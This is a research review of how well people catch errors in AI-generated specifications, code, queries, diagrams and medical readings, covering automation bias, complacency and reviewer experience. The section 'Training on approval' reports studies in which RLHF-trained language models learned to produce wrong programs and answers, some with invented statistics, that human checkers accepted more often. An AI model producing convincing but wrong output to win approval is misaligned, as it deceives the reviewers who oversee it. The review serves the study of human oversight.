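A further paper by the same team would make the preference for generated diagrams considerably more credible if new participants made similar choices, but it would add very little if it only reanalysed the same 40 people's responses.

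## How well do people detect errors when the right answer is known?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) ran an experiment in which 62 adults judged formal specifications for simulated robots. Every question had one right answer, and the average score was 45%. The survey by Klievtsova and colleagues contained no incorrect diagrams, so it could not measure how well people detect errors.

### Would these rules win the game?

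Siu and colleagues used a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. The blue team's plans had to obey a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for stating what must be true and when. For example, a rule might require a robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and stay out of a certain square throughout.

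A specification was valid only if every plan that obeyed it would win the game for blue. Participants had three possible answers:

- The specification is valid.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plans that satisfy it would lose.

Participants practised with feedback, then judged 30 cases picked at random from 60. They earned $0.67 for each correct answer, and those with the best scores earned another $25.

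Participants scored 45% on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. But this was slightly worse than answering "valid" every time, which would have scored about 50% because half the specifications were valid. Scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

### Affirmation bias

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but more often than not they were wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge an output valid whether or not it is.

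The poor result on losing specifications is less striking than it looks, because a blind guesser would also get about two-thirds of them wrong, and participants who sensed a problem but picked the wrong reason got no credit. The evidence for bias is the difference between the results on losing and valid specifications, since blind guessing would do equally badly on both.

The researchers suspect that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Such a plan shows that blue can win, but a valid specification must rule out every losing plan. A reviewer could make the same mistake with candidate C from the invoice example, where payment and approval run in parallel. The manager may approve the 5,000-euro invoice before the clerk pays it, and a reviewer who traces only that sequence will find nothing wrong.

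Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar bias in a task with only two possible answers. They gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, short programs with assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Participants could assume the program was right, and had to say whether the assertion described it correctly.

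They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they could tell the two apart, but not well. If reviewers accepted drafts at the same rates, then out of 100 drafts, 80 of them correct, they would accept about 59 correct drafts and 10 incorrect ones. The share of incorrect drafts would fall from 20% to 15%, but the reviewers would also reject 21 correct drafts.

The gap between accepting correct assertions and catching incorrect ones was widest for a program that lists the items two lists share, showing each item once. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but failed if an item appeared twice in the first list. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the mistake. The bias toward accepting assertions is an average and did not hold for every program. For one that matches brackets,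 82% caught the incorrect assertion and only 18% accepted the correct one.

Training in logic doesn't seem to remove the difficulty. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which logic students and researchers judged whether a sequence of events satisfied a specification. These participants did considerably better than the capture-the-flag group, but in one round their accuracy was not reliably above 50% when the sequence broke the specification.

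### Plain English, confidence and familiarity

To test whether notation affected accuracy, Siu and colleagues showed some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither did the length of the specification or the depth of its nesting, although all the specifications were fairly short.

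Kaufman and colleagues also found no overall gain in the programmers' accuracy from English comments describing what each assertion checked, even when the comments matched the assertion exactly. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required were worse than exact ones, but they made people more confident than having no comment, with average ratings of 4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5.

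Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both experiments. The capture-the-flag participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for a supervisor to use. The programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. A firm that asks reviewers to escalate only the drafts they feel unsure about would therefore miss many of the bad drafts.

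Familiarity with formal methods, the field that uses such specifications, helped a little. Its correlation with the capture-the-flag score was 0.279, which means it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how participants ranked. The 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were also overconfident, as they were very sure of their answers and no less sure when they were wrong.

Thirteen people are too few to say much about experts. Siu and colleagues also note that formal methods specialists rarely check specifications by hand, so they may have known the symbols well but not practised this task.

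### Queries that run and give the wrong answer

Database queries are closer to ordinary office work. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025, *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*) recruited 20 people who knew SQL, the standard language for database queries. Ten asked questions in English and could check and edit the queries GPT-4o wrote, while the other ten wrote their own. Everyone attempted the same 12 questions.

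Participants who used the language model took 31% less time per query but got only 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. The accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and one participant's system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Excluding that participant raises the score with the language model to 50%.

These scores measure the person and the software together, so they aren't detection rates, but they do show what the undetected errors looked like. Of the 65 wrong answers in the language-model group, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. One question asked how many authors were named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query that also counted authors with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams. They got 39 instead of 21, and nothing on the screen would have alerted them to the error.

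Ipeirotis and Zheng also recorded people thinking aloud. Four participants with the language model had recordings that were clear enough to use. They made satisfied remarks on 23 tasks and got 10 of those tasks wrong.

It matters whether reviewers already know that an error exists. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) studied 917 programming students who received generated code with deliberately planted bugs. Students often fixed these bugs quickly, but they already knew from automatic tests that the code failed, so the result is evidence about repairing errors rather than detecting them. The author who accepts 39 Adams has no failed test to start from.

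A second language model can point out possible problems, but it may point to the wrong ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. The developers found more of the minor problems with the reviews than without them, but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

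### What people find in BPMN diagrams

The most detailed evidence on process models is still Haisjackl and colleagues' study of twelve people with modelling experience. The study predates language models, and the researchers planted the faults by hand in two diagrams. The one about muesli had 13 tasks and 14 faults, and the one about launching a product had 45 tasks and 25 faults. Participants worked on paper, without a written description of either process, and knew that they were looking for faults.

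Together, the twelve could have made 168 correct finds in the muesli diagram, and they made 67, or 40%. In the larger diagram they made 199 out of 300, or 66%. Size evidently wasn't the main obstacle. What mattered more was the kind of fault, as the counts for some of them show:

| Planted fault | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd extra task, such as "go for a smoke" | 33 of 36 | 92% |
| Wrong use of a parallel or exclusive gateway | 105 of 120 | 88% |
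| Less obvious extra task, such as "check stock market news" | 15 of 24 | 63% |
| Repeated payment or swapped department labels | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Wrong use of an event-based gateway | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Unnecessary crossing of lines | 6 of 36 | 17% |

An event-based gateway waits for the first of several events, such as a customer's reply or a deadline. It is less common than the other two types. Some participants said they didn't know it well, but they were good at finding faults in the symbols they knew.

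Participants found the semantic errors in 55 of 84 cases (65%). This is less reassuring than it looks, because five of the seven errors were tasks that didn't belong in the process. Three of those were close to jokes, such as the accounts clerk going out for a smoke, and a language model is unlikely to make errors like that. Participants missed the other two errors, the repeated payment and the swapped labels, 71% of the time. These two are more like Candidate C, because every task looks reasonable and the error lies in when it happens or who does it.

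Haisjackl and colleagues saw participants check the diagrams in three ways. Most looked over the whole diagram first and then followed the arrows from the start. A few began reading at once, though two of the three who did so with the muesli diagram looked over the larger one first. Two people worked from a mental list of fault types, searching the diagram for each in turn. One of them made up to nine passes and was the only participant to find all the crossing lines, because she had looked for them specifically.

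Rereading the diagram without a list helped little. Nearly all participants who started with an overview found most of their faults on the first pass and rarely found more than one other on a second pass. The researchers say their sample is too small to show which strategy works best.

Participants also raised 84 false alarms alongside their 266 correct finds, so about one mark in four was wrong. Many false alarms came from gaps in their knowledge of BPMN. One person insisted that two tasks had to follow a certain symbol, which the notation doesn't require. A single task could also mislead someone about the whole process. After reading "check stock market news", one participant decided that the whole product launch was about shares and criticised the steps for ordering materials.

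### Detection rates for spreadsheets and code

Twelve people are too few to establish a general detection rate, but researchers have studied spreadsheet inspection for decades. Spreadsheets, like process models, are often made by people who know the business better than the software. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants and reports that they found 60% of the errors on average.

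Panko reports that people working alone find 20% to 40% of the errors when they inspect program code. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, Aurigemma and Panko (2010) put the figure at 40% to 60%. The true figure probably depends on the code and the errors, but even in the higher range, a careful person working alone misses about half.

Detection rates also vary widely by type of error. Aurigemma and Panko describe an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people, who had used spreadsheets for nearly seven years on average, found 37% of the planted errors. More than half noticed when a formula included too many cells, but only 38% noticed a formula that added where it should have multiplied, and 15% noticed a number stored as text. In contrast, 82% of the software tools caught the number stored as text.

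Panko warns that missing elements are especially hard to find, yet the error people found most often in Anderson's results, at 58%, was a formula that left out a variable. Someone who knows what a formula should calculate can see that a variable is missing. But if a whole step is missing, like the handling of refusals in the invoice example, there may be nothing on the page to make a reviewer think of it.

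Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes people make naturally. Aurigemma and Panko tested this by having students inspect spreadsheets that contained other students' own mistakes. The students' detection rates were similar to those in experiments with planted errors, which makes the earlier rates more credible. Automatic checkers did far worse than earlier tests had suggested, and two common ones were almost useless on the natural errors. People may still detect language models' mistakes at a different rate, since those mistakes may differ from both planted errors and natural human ones.

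These rates are for individual errors, but a reviewer who only has to accept or reject a draft needs to find just one. Suppose a diagram has three errors and the reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting each, independently of the others. The reviewer has a 94% chance of finding at least one but only a 22% chance of finding all three. Drafts with many errors are therefore fairly easy to reject but hard to repair. A draft with a single error, such as a misplaced payment, is harder to reject because there is only one error to find.

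### When experts disagree about the answer

All these scores depend on an agreed right answer, and in modelling there may not be one. In *Applying Large Language Models in Knowledge Graph-based Enterprise Modeling*, Reitemeyer and Fill (2025) asked 12 experts to classify concepts from the justice system in ArchiMate, a notation for how an organisation's abilities, roles and software fit together. Each question offered three to five kinds of element. An expert might have to decide, for example, whether "electronic court filing" should appear as a capability or a resource.

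Between 6 and 9 of the 12 experts (50% to 75%) agreed on the most popular first choice. Their experience with ArchiMate ranged from beginner to master, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Reitemeyer and Fill put the same questions to ChatGPT-4o 20 times, and 85% to 100% of the runs agreed on the first choice, which was usually also the experts' favourite. The researchers describe this agreement as greater accuracy, but it shows only that the model is consistent, because making the same mistake 20 times would also produce 100% agreement. ChatGPT also gave a quarter of the irrelevant elements a high probability of being suitable.

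Even a carefully prepared answer key can be wrong. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on ontologies (formal descriptions of the concepts in a field), a language model and trained human annotators disagreed on 16 cases. The annotators reviewed these cases and accepted that some of their own answers had been oversights. But they could see the model's reasoning during the review, so some may have agreed too readily because of affirmation bias. A fairer check would have hidden which answer came from the model.

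For process models, this kind of disagreement should mainly affect matters of preference, such as how finely to divide the work, rather than whether a payment needs approval first.

### What should hold for process models

Affirmation bias is the finding most likely to apply to process models too. It appeared with both robot rules and program assertions, among people with very different training. The bias seems to arise when there are many possible cases and a single acceptable one proves little, which is also true of a process diagram. The weak link between confidence and accuracy will probably apply as well, since neither experiment found a group whose confidence was a useful guide to whether they were wrong.

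These percentages shouldn't be applied to diagram review at work. The 45% comes from an unfamiliar game with three possible answers and equal numbers of valid and invalid specifications. Workplace reviewers may know from experience that most drafts are sound, which could make them quicker to accept the next one.

Domain experts also differ from everyone tested here. Haisjackl and colleagues' participants could read gateways but had no experience running a muesli company. An accounts clerk who knows the business but not the notation would probably be quicker to see that a customer could pay twice, provided they could work out from the symbols that the diagram allows it. The 88% detection rate for ordinary gateway faults almost certainly wouldn't hold for someone who has never learned what the plus sign means.

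Generated diagrams may also offer fewer visible clues to their errors than the ones Haisjackl and colleagues prepared. The language models in *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* did better on readability than on meaning. There is similar evidence from class diagrams, which show the kinds of things a software system handles and how they relate. Every diagram generated for *NOMAD* (2025) was syntactically correct, so the only errors left were in meaning. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) reports that unsupported, missing and contradictory elements are common in such diagrams. Both studies graded the diagrams, not the people checking them.

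It is less clear how these findings apply to choosing among candidates, because the participants judged one specification, assertion or diagram at a time. Someone who compares Candidates A and C side by side might notice that the payment has moved. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid to avoid affirmation bias, but their experiment didn't test this.

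## Why do errors pass unnoticed?

An accounts clerk might approve Candidate C, with its early payment, because the software proposed it or because they don't know what the plus sign means. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that calling every such case "over-reliance" can lead to ineffective remedies, since training and new procedures don't address all the causes. A clerk who trusts the software too much needs different help from one who checks carefully but can't read the diagram.

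### Following the aid against the evidence

In classic aviation experiments, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied two kinds of error that people make with automated aids. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice although other information contradicts it, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't point it out. A clerk who knows that the manager signs first but approves Candidate C anyway makes an error of commission. Forgetting about refused invoices because the diagram doesn't mention them is closer to an error of omission.

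*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

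Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students who had it followed 65% of these, and only one student followed none.

Pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they had five other indicators to check. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

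Even so, the students responded correctly to about 89 out of 100 events with the aid, compared with 84 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it was wrong. At those rates, the aid would stop being worth having once it was wrong about 20% of the time. This estimate is rough, because people might be more careful with a worse aid and one wrongly released payment can cost more than several good diagrams save.

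The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they put the figure at 81% on average. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task, or that it made their own responses more accurate, made more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 to 0.66).

In the results, students who thought the aid gave more false instructions tended to make fewer errors of omission (correlation -0.35) and commission (-0.44), although Skitka's commentary wrongly states the opposite. Telling reviewers that a language model is fallible may therefore achieve little if they still feel that checking is the software's job.

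### Complacency when attention is short

The students were also busy with the joystick. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A supervisor who looks over generated diagrams between phone calls is in much the same position.

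Under that kind of pressure, it makes sense to spend less time on whatever usually goes well. Success then reinforces the habit, an effect researchers call learned carelessness. A supervisor who skims twenty correct diagrams gets the same results as one who checks them all, so the risk of skimming isn't apparent until a faulty diagram arrives. After a first failure, trust drops sharply and recovers slowly, so a reviewer is likely to be more careful just after catching an error than at the end of a long run of good drafts.

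People are much less complacent about an aid when its reliability varies over time. This could help people who review process models, because some language models produce diagrams of very uneven quality from the same description. But the variation can only keep reviewers alert if they notice the bad diagrams.

Divided attention can't explain every missed error. The participants in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment had no second task and earned money for correct answers, yet they did worse than they would have done by calling every specification valid.

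### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people accept wrong suggestions to save themselves work. In the study, 2,784 online workers in the United States checked greenhouse gas figures taken from tables in company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the workers judged whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were.

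Everyone checked ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, of which four came with a wrong suggestion, and randomly varied three things:

- Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it.
- The suggestions for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%.

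Participants who had to supply the right value rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong ones, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, leaving their accuracy at 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and a fuller analysis found no reliable difference. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse judges overall, although Beck and colleagues emphasise the errors that participants accepted.

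The balance between accepting wrong diagrams and rejecting good ones matters more in practice than average accuracy. If accepting a wrong diagram is far worse than redrawing a good one, a rule that discourages reviewers from rejecting diagrams, whether wrong or good, is harmful even though accuracy stays the same. The effect could also be larger for process models, because typing a number from a table takes a few seconds, whereas an accounts clerk who rejects Candidate C may have to work out how to redraw it in a notation they barely know.

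Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. Participants may already have been trying their best, or they may have thought they could not reach the top 10%. A test of ten tables is also too short to show whether people grow careless over weeks.

#### Attitudes to AI

A week before the main task, the researchers asked people about their attitudes to AI and automation, and had answers from 1,230 of the 2,784 participants. The more sceptical half caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

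The researchers assigned the extra work at random, but they could not do the same with attitudes. Sceptical people may differ in other ways that make them better at checking, so making an enthusiast more sceptical might not make them more accurate. A manager could still use the result when choosing reviewers, because the colleague who championed the new diagram software may not be the best person to approve its output.

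#### Errors that people looked at and didn't recognise

How often participants caught errors also depended heavily on the knowledge required. They caught 82% of suggestions with a misspelt number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column of the table, but only 31% when they had to understand the rules for reporting emissions. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on correct ones, and about as long on tables they misjudged as on those they got right.

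Trust or laziness alone can't easily explain why these errors pass unnoticed, because someone can compare two numbers carefully and still not know that the rules exclude one of them. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes people would have made anyway. A clerk who approves Candidate C without knowing what a parallel gateway does might also approve it if a colleague had drawn it.

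### Losing the skill that checking needs

Reviewers can also lose knowledge they once had. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes this argument about operators in industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Finding the fault requires an understanding of the process, and stepping in requires manual skill, but the operator no longer gets the daily practice that keeps both fresh.

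Bainbridge cites research in which experienced operators moved a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting. She warns that an experienced operator who has spent years only watching "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also recall their knowledge of the process less efficiently when they seldom use it. *Ironies of Automation* therefore recommends more training for these operators, even though the machine does most of their work.

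*AI and the ironies of automation* applies the same argument to people who check the output of language models. The argument fits process modelling fairly well. A modeller who draws an invoice process must decide where every arrow goes, and so has to ask the clerk what happens when the manager refuses to approve an invoice. Someone who only approves finished diagrams can go months without asking that question.

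The evidence is indirect, because comparing experienced with inexperienced operators shows how much skill helps but not how quickly it fades. Reviewers also keep reading diagrams, so they may remember the notation but lose the habit of looking for what is missing.

Most domain experts never had modelling experience, but they can lose their knowledge of the work. If software takes over checking the invoices as well as drawing the process, the clerk will gradually lose knowledge of the exceptions that only someone doing the job would know about.

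### Rare errors are easier to miss

As language models improve, reviewers see fewer errors, which can make each one harder to catch. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, based on visual search experiments in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, partly because they stop looking sooner and become more inclined to answer that there is no target.

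A reviewer who checks 100 models sees 40 faulty ones if the error rate is 40%, but only two if it is 2%. The next table uses made-up miss rates to show what could happen if the reviewer also became less vigilant.

| Error rate | Faulty models in 100 | Share missed | Faulty models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| 2% | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |

If the error rate falls far enough, a reviewer will accept fewer faulty models, however much less carefully they check. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer is twice as likely to miss a faulty model as at 40%, but accepts only about one per 100 models reviewed, instead of 12. Even a reviewer who accepted every model without checking would let through only two.

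A smaller improvement in the error rate may not reduce the number of faulty models accepted. If the error rate among 100 models halved from 40% to 20% but the share of faulty models missed rose from 30% to 70%, the reviewer would accept 14 faulty models instead of 12. The number accepted also depends on how many models are generated. Suppose a firm generates 1,000 diagrams because they have become cheap, and 2% of them are faulty. If reviewers miss 60% of the faulty ones, the firm would again accept 12.

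Reviewing also becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. In the example, the reviewer at first catches a faulty model about once every four checks. At a 2% error rate, it takes 125 checks on average to catch one. Reviewers are unlikely to keep up the same effort, and a manager might reasonably ask whether reviewing every diagram is still worthwhile.

The effect may be weaker for process models than for X-ray images. A reviewer doesn't search a diagram for one known shape, and someone who uses a checklist to follow every arrow may do so however rare the errors are. But the experiments on detecting errors used far more errors than a good language model would make. Half of Siu and colleagues' specifications were invalid, and four of the seven scored suggestions in *Bias in the Loop* were wrong. If people are less vigilant when errors are rare, reviewers probably catch a smaller share of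 errors in everyday work than they did in these experiments.

### Does a neat diagram look more correct?

Reviewers might check a tidy diagram less carefully than a messy one. When a person draws a diagram by hand, crossed lines and uneven spacing can be a sign of hurried work. But layout software can arrange a generated diagram neatly whether its logic is right or wrong, so neatness is not useful evidence that the diagram is correct.

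It is unclear whether a neat layout misleads reviewers. Haisjackl and colleagues' participants reported only 6 of 36 unnecessary line crossings, and people who don't notice bad layout may not be much impressed by good layout either, although it could still influence them without their realising. A proper test would show people the same faulty diagram in a neat and a messy layout and compare how often they accepted it.

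### Training on approval

Language models may also learn to produce errors that people accept. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of output that people rate highly. If raters miss certain errors, the training can reward outputs that contain them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one test, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a generated program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs generated before RLHF and 47.9% of those generated after it. RLHF hardly made the programs more likely to be correct.

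The students relied on a handful of simple tests, which many of the faulty programs passed. The wrong programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer small, separate parts, so neatness doesn't explain the missed errors. Neither does complacency, because the students spent slightly longer on each program after the training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

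The researchers' choice of reward helps explain this. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs, so they rewarded the language model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They had seen in a pilot study that people often judge programs with a few simple tests, and the reward agreed fairly well with the students' verdicts. But this meant the language model was trained directly to pass easy tests and only indirectly to win approval.

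In a second task, people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long text. Training the model raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41% to 65% or from 47% to 70%, depending on the reward used. Some of the trained model's arguments used invented evidence, including statistics that participants found convincing.

Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The software that scored the answers had no access to the text at all. A language model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

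Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two rewards in the question task, using a newer language model, the full texts and several other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had brought no improvement. They didn't repeat the study with people or retrain the programming model. They found that the programming model's setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may be why the code became so dense.

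The original experiment still shows that people can work hard and yet accept nearly half of the wrong programs they review. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF causes the problem. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products.

Process models could have a similar problem. A reviewer who traces one large invoice and one small one through a diagram is much like a student who runs two easy tests. If developers rewarded a language model for diagrams that such reviewers approve, it could learn to get the ordinary cases right without getting better at the exceptions.

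### Rejecting good advice

People are sometimes reluctant to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than a person's, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite 2015 research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans overall. A clerk who caught a misplaced payment last week might reject Candidate B this week only because the same software drew it.

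Rejecting a correct diagram is an easy error to overlook because nobody pays a wrong invoice as a result. But the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment rejected 26% of the correct assertions. Reviewers who rejected correct diagrams that often would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save. Such rejections don't necessarily reflect aversion, since people also reject correct work when they misunderstand it.

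Automation bias also varies widely between settings. In aviation experiments, the share of people who followed false instructions has ranged from none to nearly all. People who are confident in their own judgement tend to rely less on automated aids. Pilots with about 440 hours of flying noticed more failures than non-pilots, though both groups showed some complacency. An accounts clerk who reviews their own department's process may therefore be harder to mislead than a student in a flight simulator, at least about the steps they carry out every week.

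## Does experience protect reviewers from accepting wrong outputs?

Experience partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong outputs, and how much depends on the kind of experience. An accounts clerk with twenty years in the job, a consultant who draws process models every week, and a colleague who works with a chatbot all day could all be called experienced reviewers, but they would probably miss different errors in the same diagram.

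Candidate C lets the firm pay a 5,000-euro invoice before the manager has approved it. The consultant can tell from the plus sign that payment may come first, and the clerk knows that the firm doesn't allow this. The chatbot user may know neither, but should have a better idea than the other two of how often such drafts are wrong and where to look for errors, for instance at any step where this firm departs from usual practice.

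### Better judgement or just more rejections?

Reviewers may accept fewer wrong drafts because they reject more drafts overall, not because they have become better at recognising wrong ones. Suppose three reviewers, with made-up acceptance rates, each check the same 100 drafts, of which 80 are correct.

| Reviewer | Accepts of the correct drafts | Accepts of the wrong drafts | Wrong drafts accepted | Correct drafts rejected |
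|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 90% | 50% | 10 | 8 |
| Better judge | 90% | 30% | 6 | 8 |
| Harsher judge | 70% | 30% | 6 | 24 |

Researchers can't tell a better judge from a harsher one if they show people only wrong drafts. The difference matters a lot to a firm, because the harsher judge sends back 16 more good diagrams.

Experience can also change how much reviewers trust their own judgement. Reviewers who trust it more will overrule the software more often, which helps only when they are right.

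### Experience with the work

The clearest evidence on domain experience comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting what a breast X-ray shows. They saw each image with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. These ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

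Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the size and average experience of each group:

| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Nearly 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the average veteran rated five or six of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the average beginner two or three. The veterans did much better but still got more than half wrong. Eight extra months of practice made little difference.

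The experienced reviewers' advantage looks like better judgement rather than general distrust of the AI. If they had simply distrusted it more, they should also have rejected more of its correct ratings, but they did at least as well as the beginners on the mammograms it rated correctly.

It is harder to tell whether the veterans resisted the advice or just read the images better. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without AI, so the veterans might have done better on those 12 anyway. The distinction hardly matters to a firm choosing a reviewer, since fewer errors get through either way. It matters more that there were only five veterans, too few to estimate the size of the advantage precisely.

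The groups also differed in confidence. The beginners' median confidence was 9 out of 10 in the AI's accuracy and 2 in their own ratings. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this may have made them more willing to follow wrong suggestions. It is reasonable for someone five months into the job to defer to a system that has just been right ten times in a row.

#### False alarms and silent omissions

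The effect of experience may depend on whether the AI flags something harmless or misses something serious. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers who looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. On scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Nine readers is a very small sample, but the pattern matches the mammography result.

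Professional readers do much less well when the AI fails to flag a cancer. Yan Chen and colleagues tested ten mammography readers, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers that the tool missed, the readers found a median of 71% without it but only 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The tool's false alarms did no such harm, as the readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that it wrongly flagged when they used it and 21% when they didn't. The report has no breakdown by experience, so the most experienced readers may have missed fewer cancers than the rest.

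A clerk reviewing a process diagram can see a misplaced task and object to it. The missing step for refused invoices is more like the unmarked cancer, because nothing in the diagram points to it, and even a clerk who handles refusals every month may overlook it.

#### A larger study with a different result

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, compared how well 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference value. AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Years of experience didn't predict which radiologists it helped, and neither did specialising in chest imaging or having used AI tools before.

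This is compatible with the mammography result because Yu and colleagues measured the overall gain from AI, and most of the AI's predictions were good. In about 176,000 judgements, the AI was within 20 points of the reference value, and the radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. The AI was wrong by more than 80 points in only 371 judgements, and in those the radiologists' estimates got about 17 points worse. Even if the experienced radiologists had resisted those 371 predictions much better than their colleagues, their average gain would hardly have changed.

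The studies also differed in the range of experience they covered. Yu and colleagues split the radiologists at the median of six years, so the less experienced half could include people with several years of practice. Most of the radiologists in the mammography experiment had been reading mammograms for about a year or less.

Radiologists' skill without AI didn't predict how much they gained from it either, although earlier researchers had often assumed that weaker readers benefit most. Yu and colleagues show how easily chance can create that impression. A radiologist who has bad luck with an X-ray will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI, so the improvement looks like a benefit of the AI. The researchers avoided this by measuring skill on one set of X-rays and the gain on another. When they deliberately used the same X-rays for both, a strong but false link appeared.

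Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it. A firm that wants accurate reviews should therefore still prefer a skilled reviewer, even if that reviewer gains no more from the software than anyone else.

Radiologists can also give AI predictions too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists did this in the experiment behind these data, and that the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own assessment as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. Reviewers of process models could make the same mistake. If a clerk and a language model both work from one ambiguous description, they may agree only because they misread it in the same way.

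### Experience with the notation

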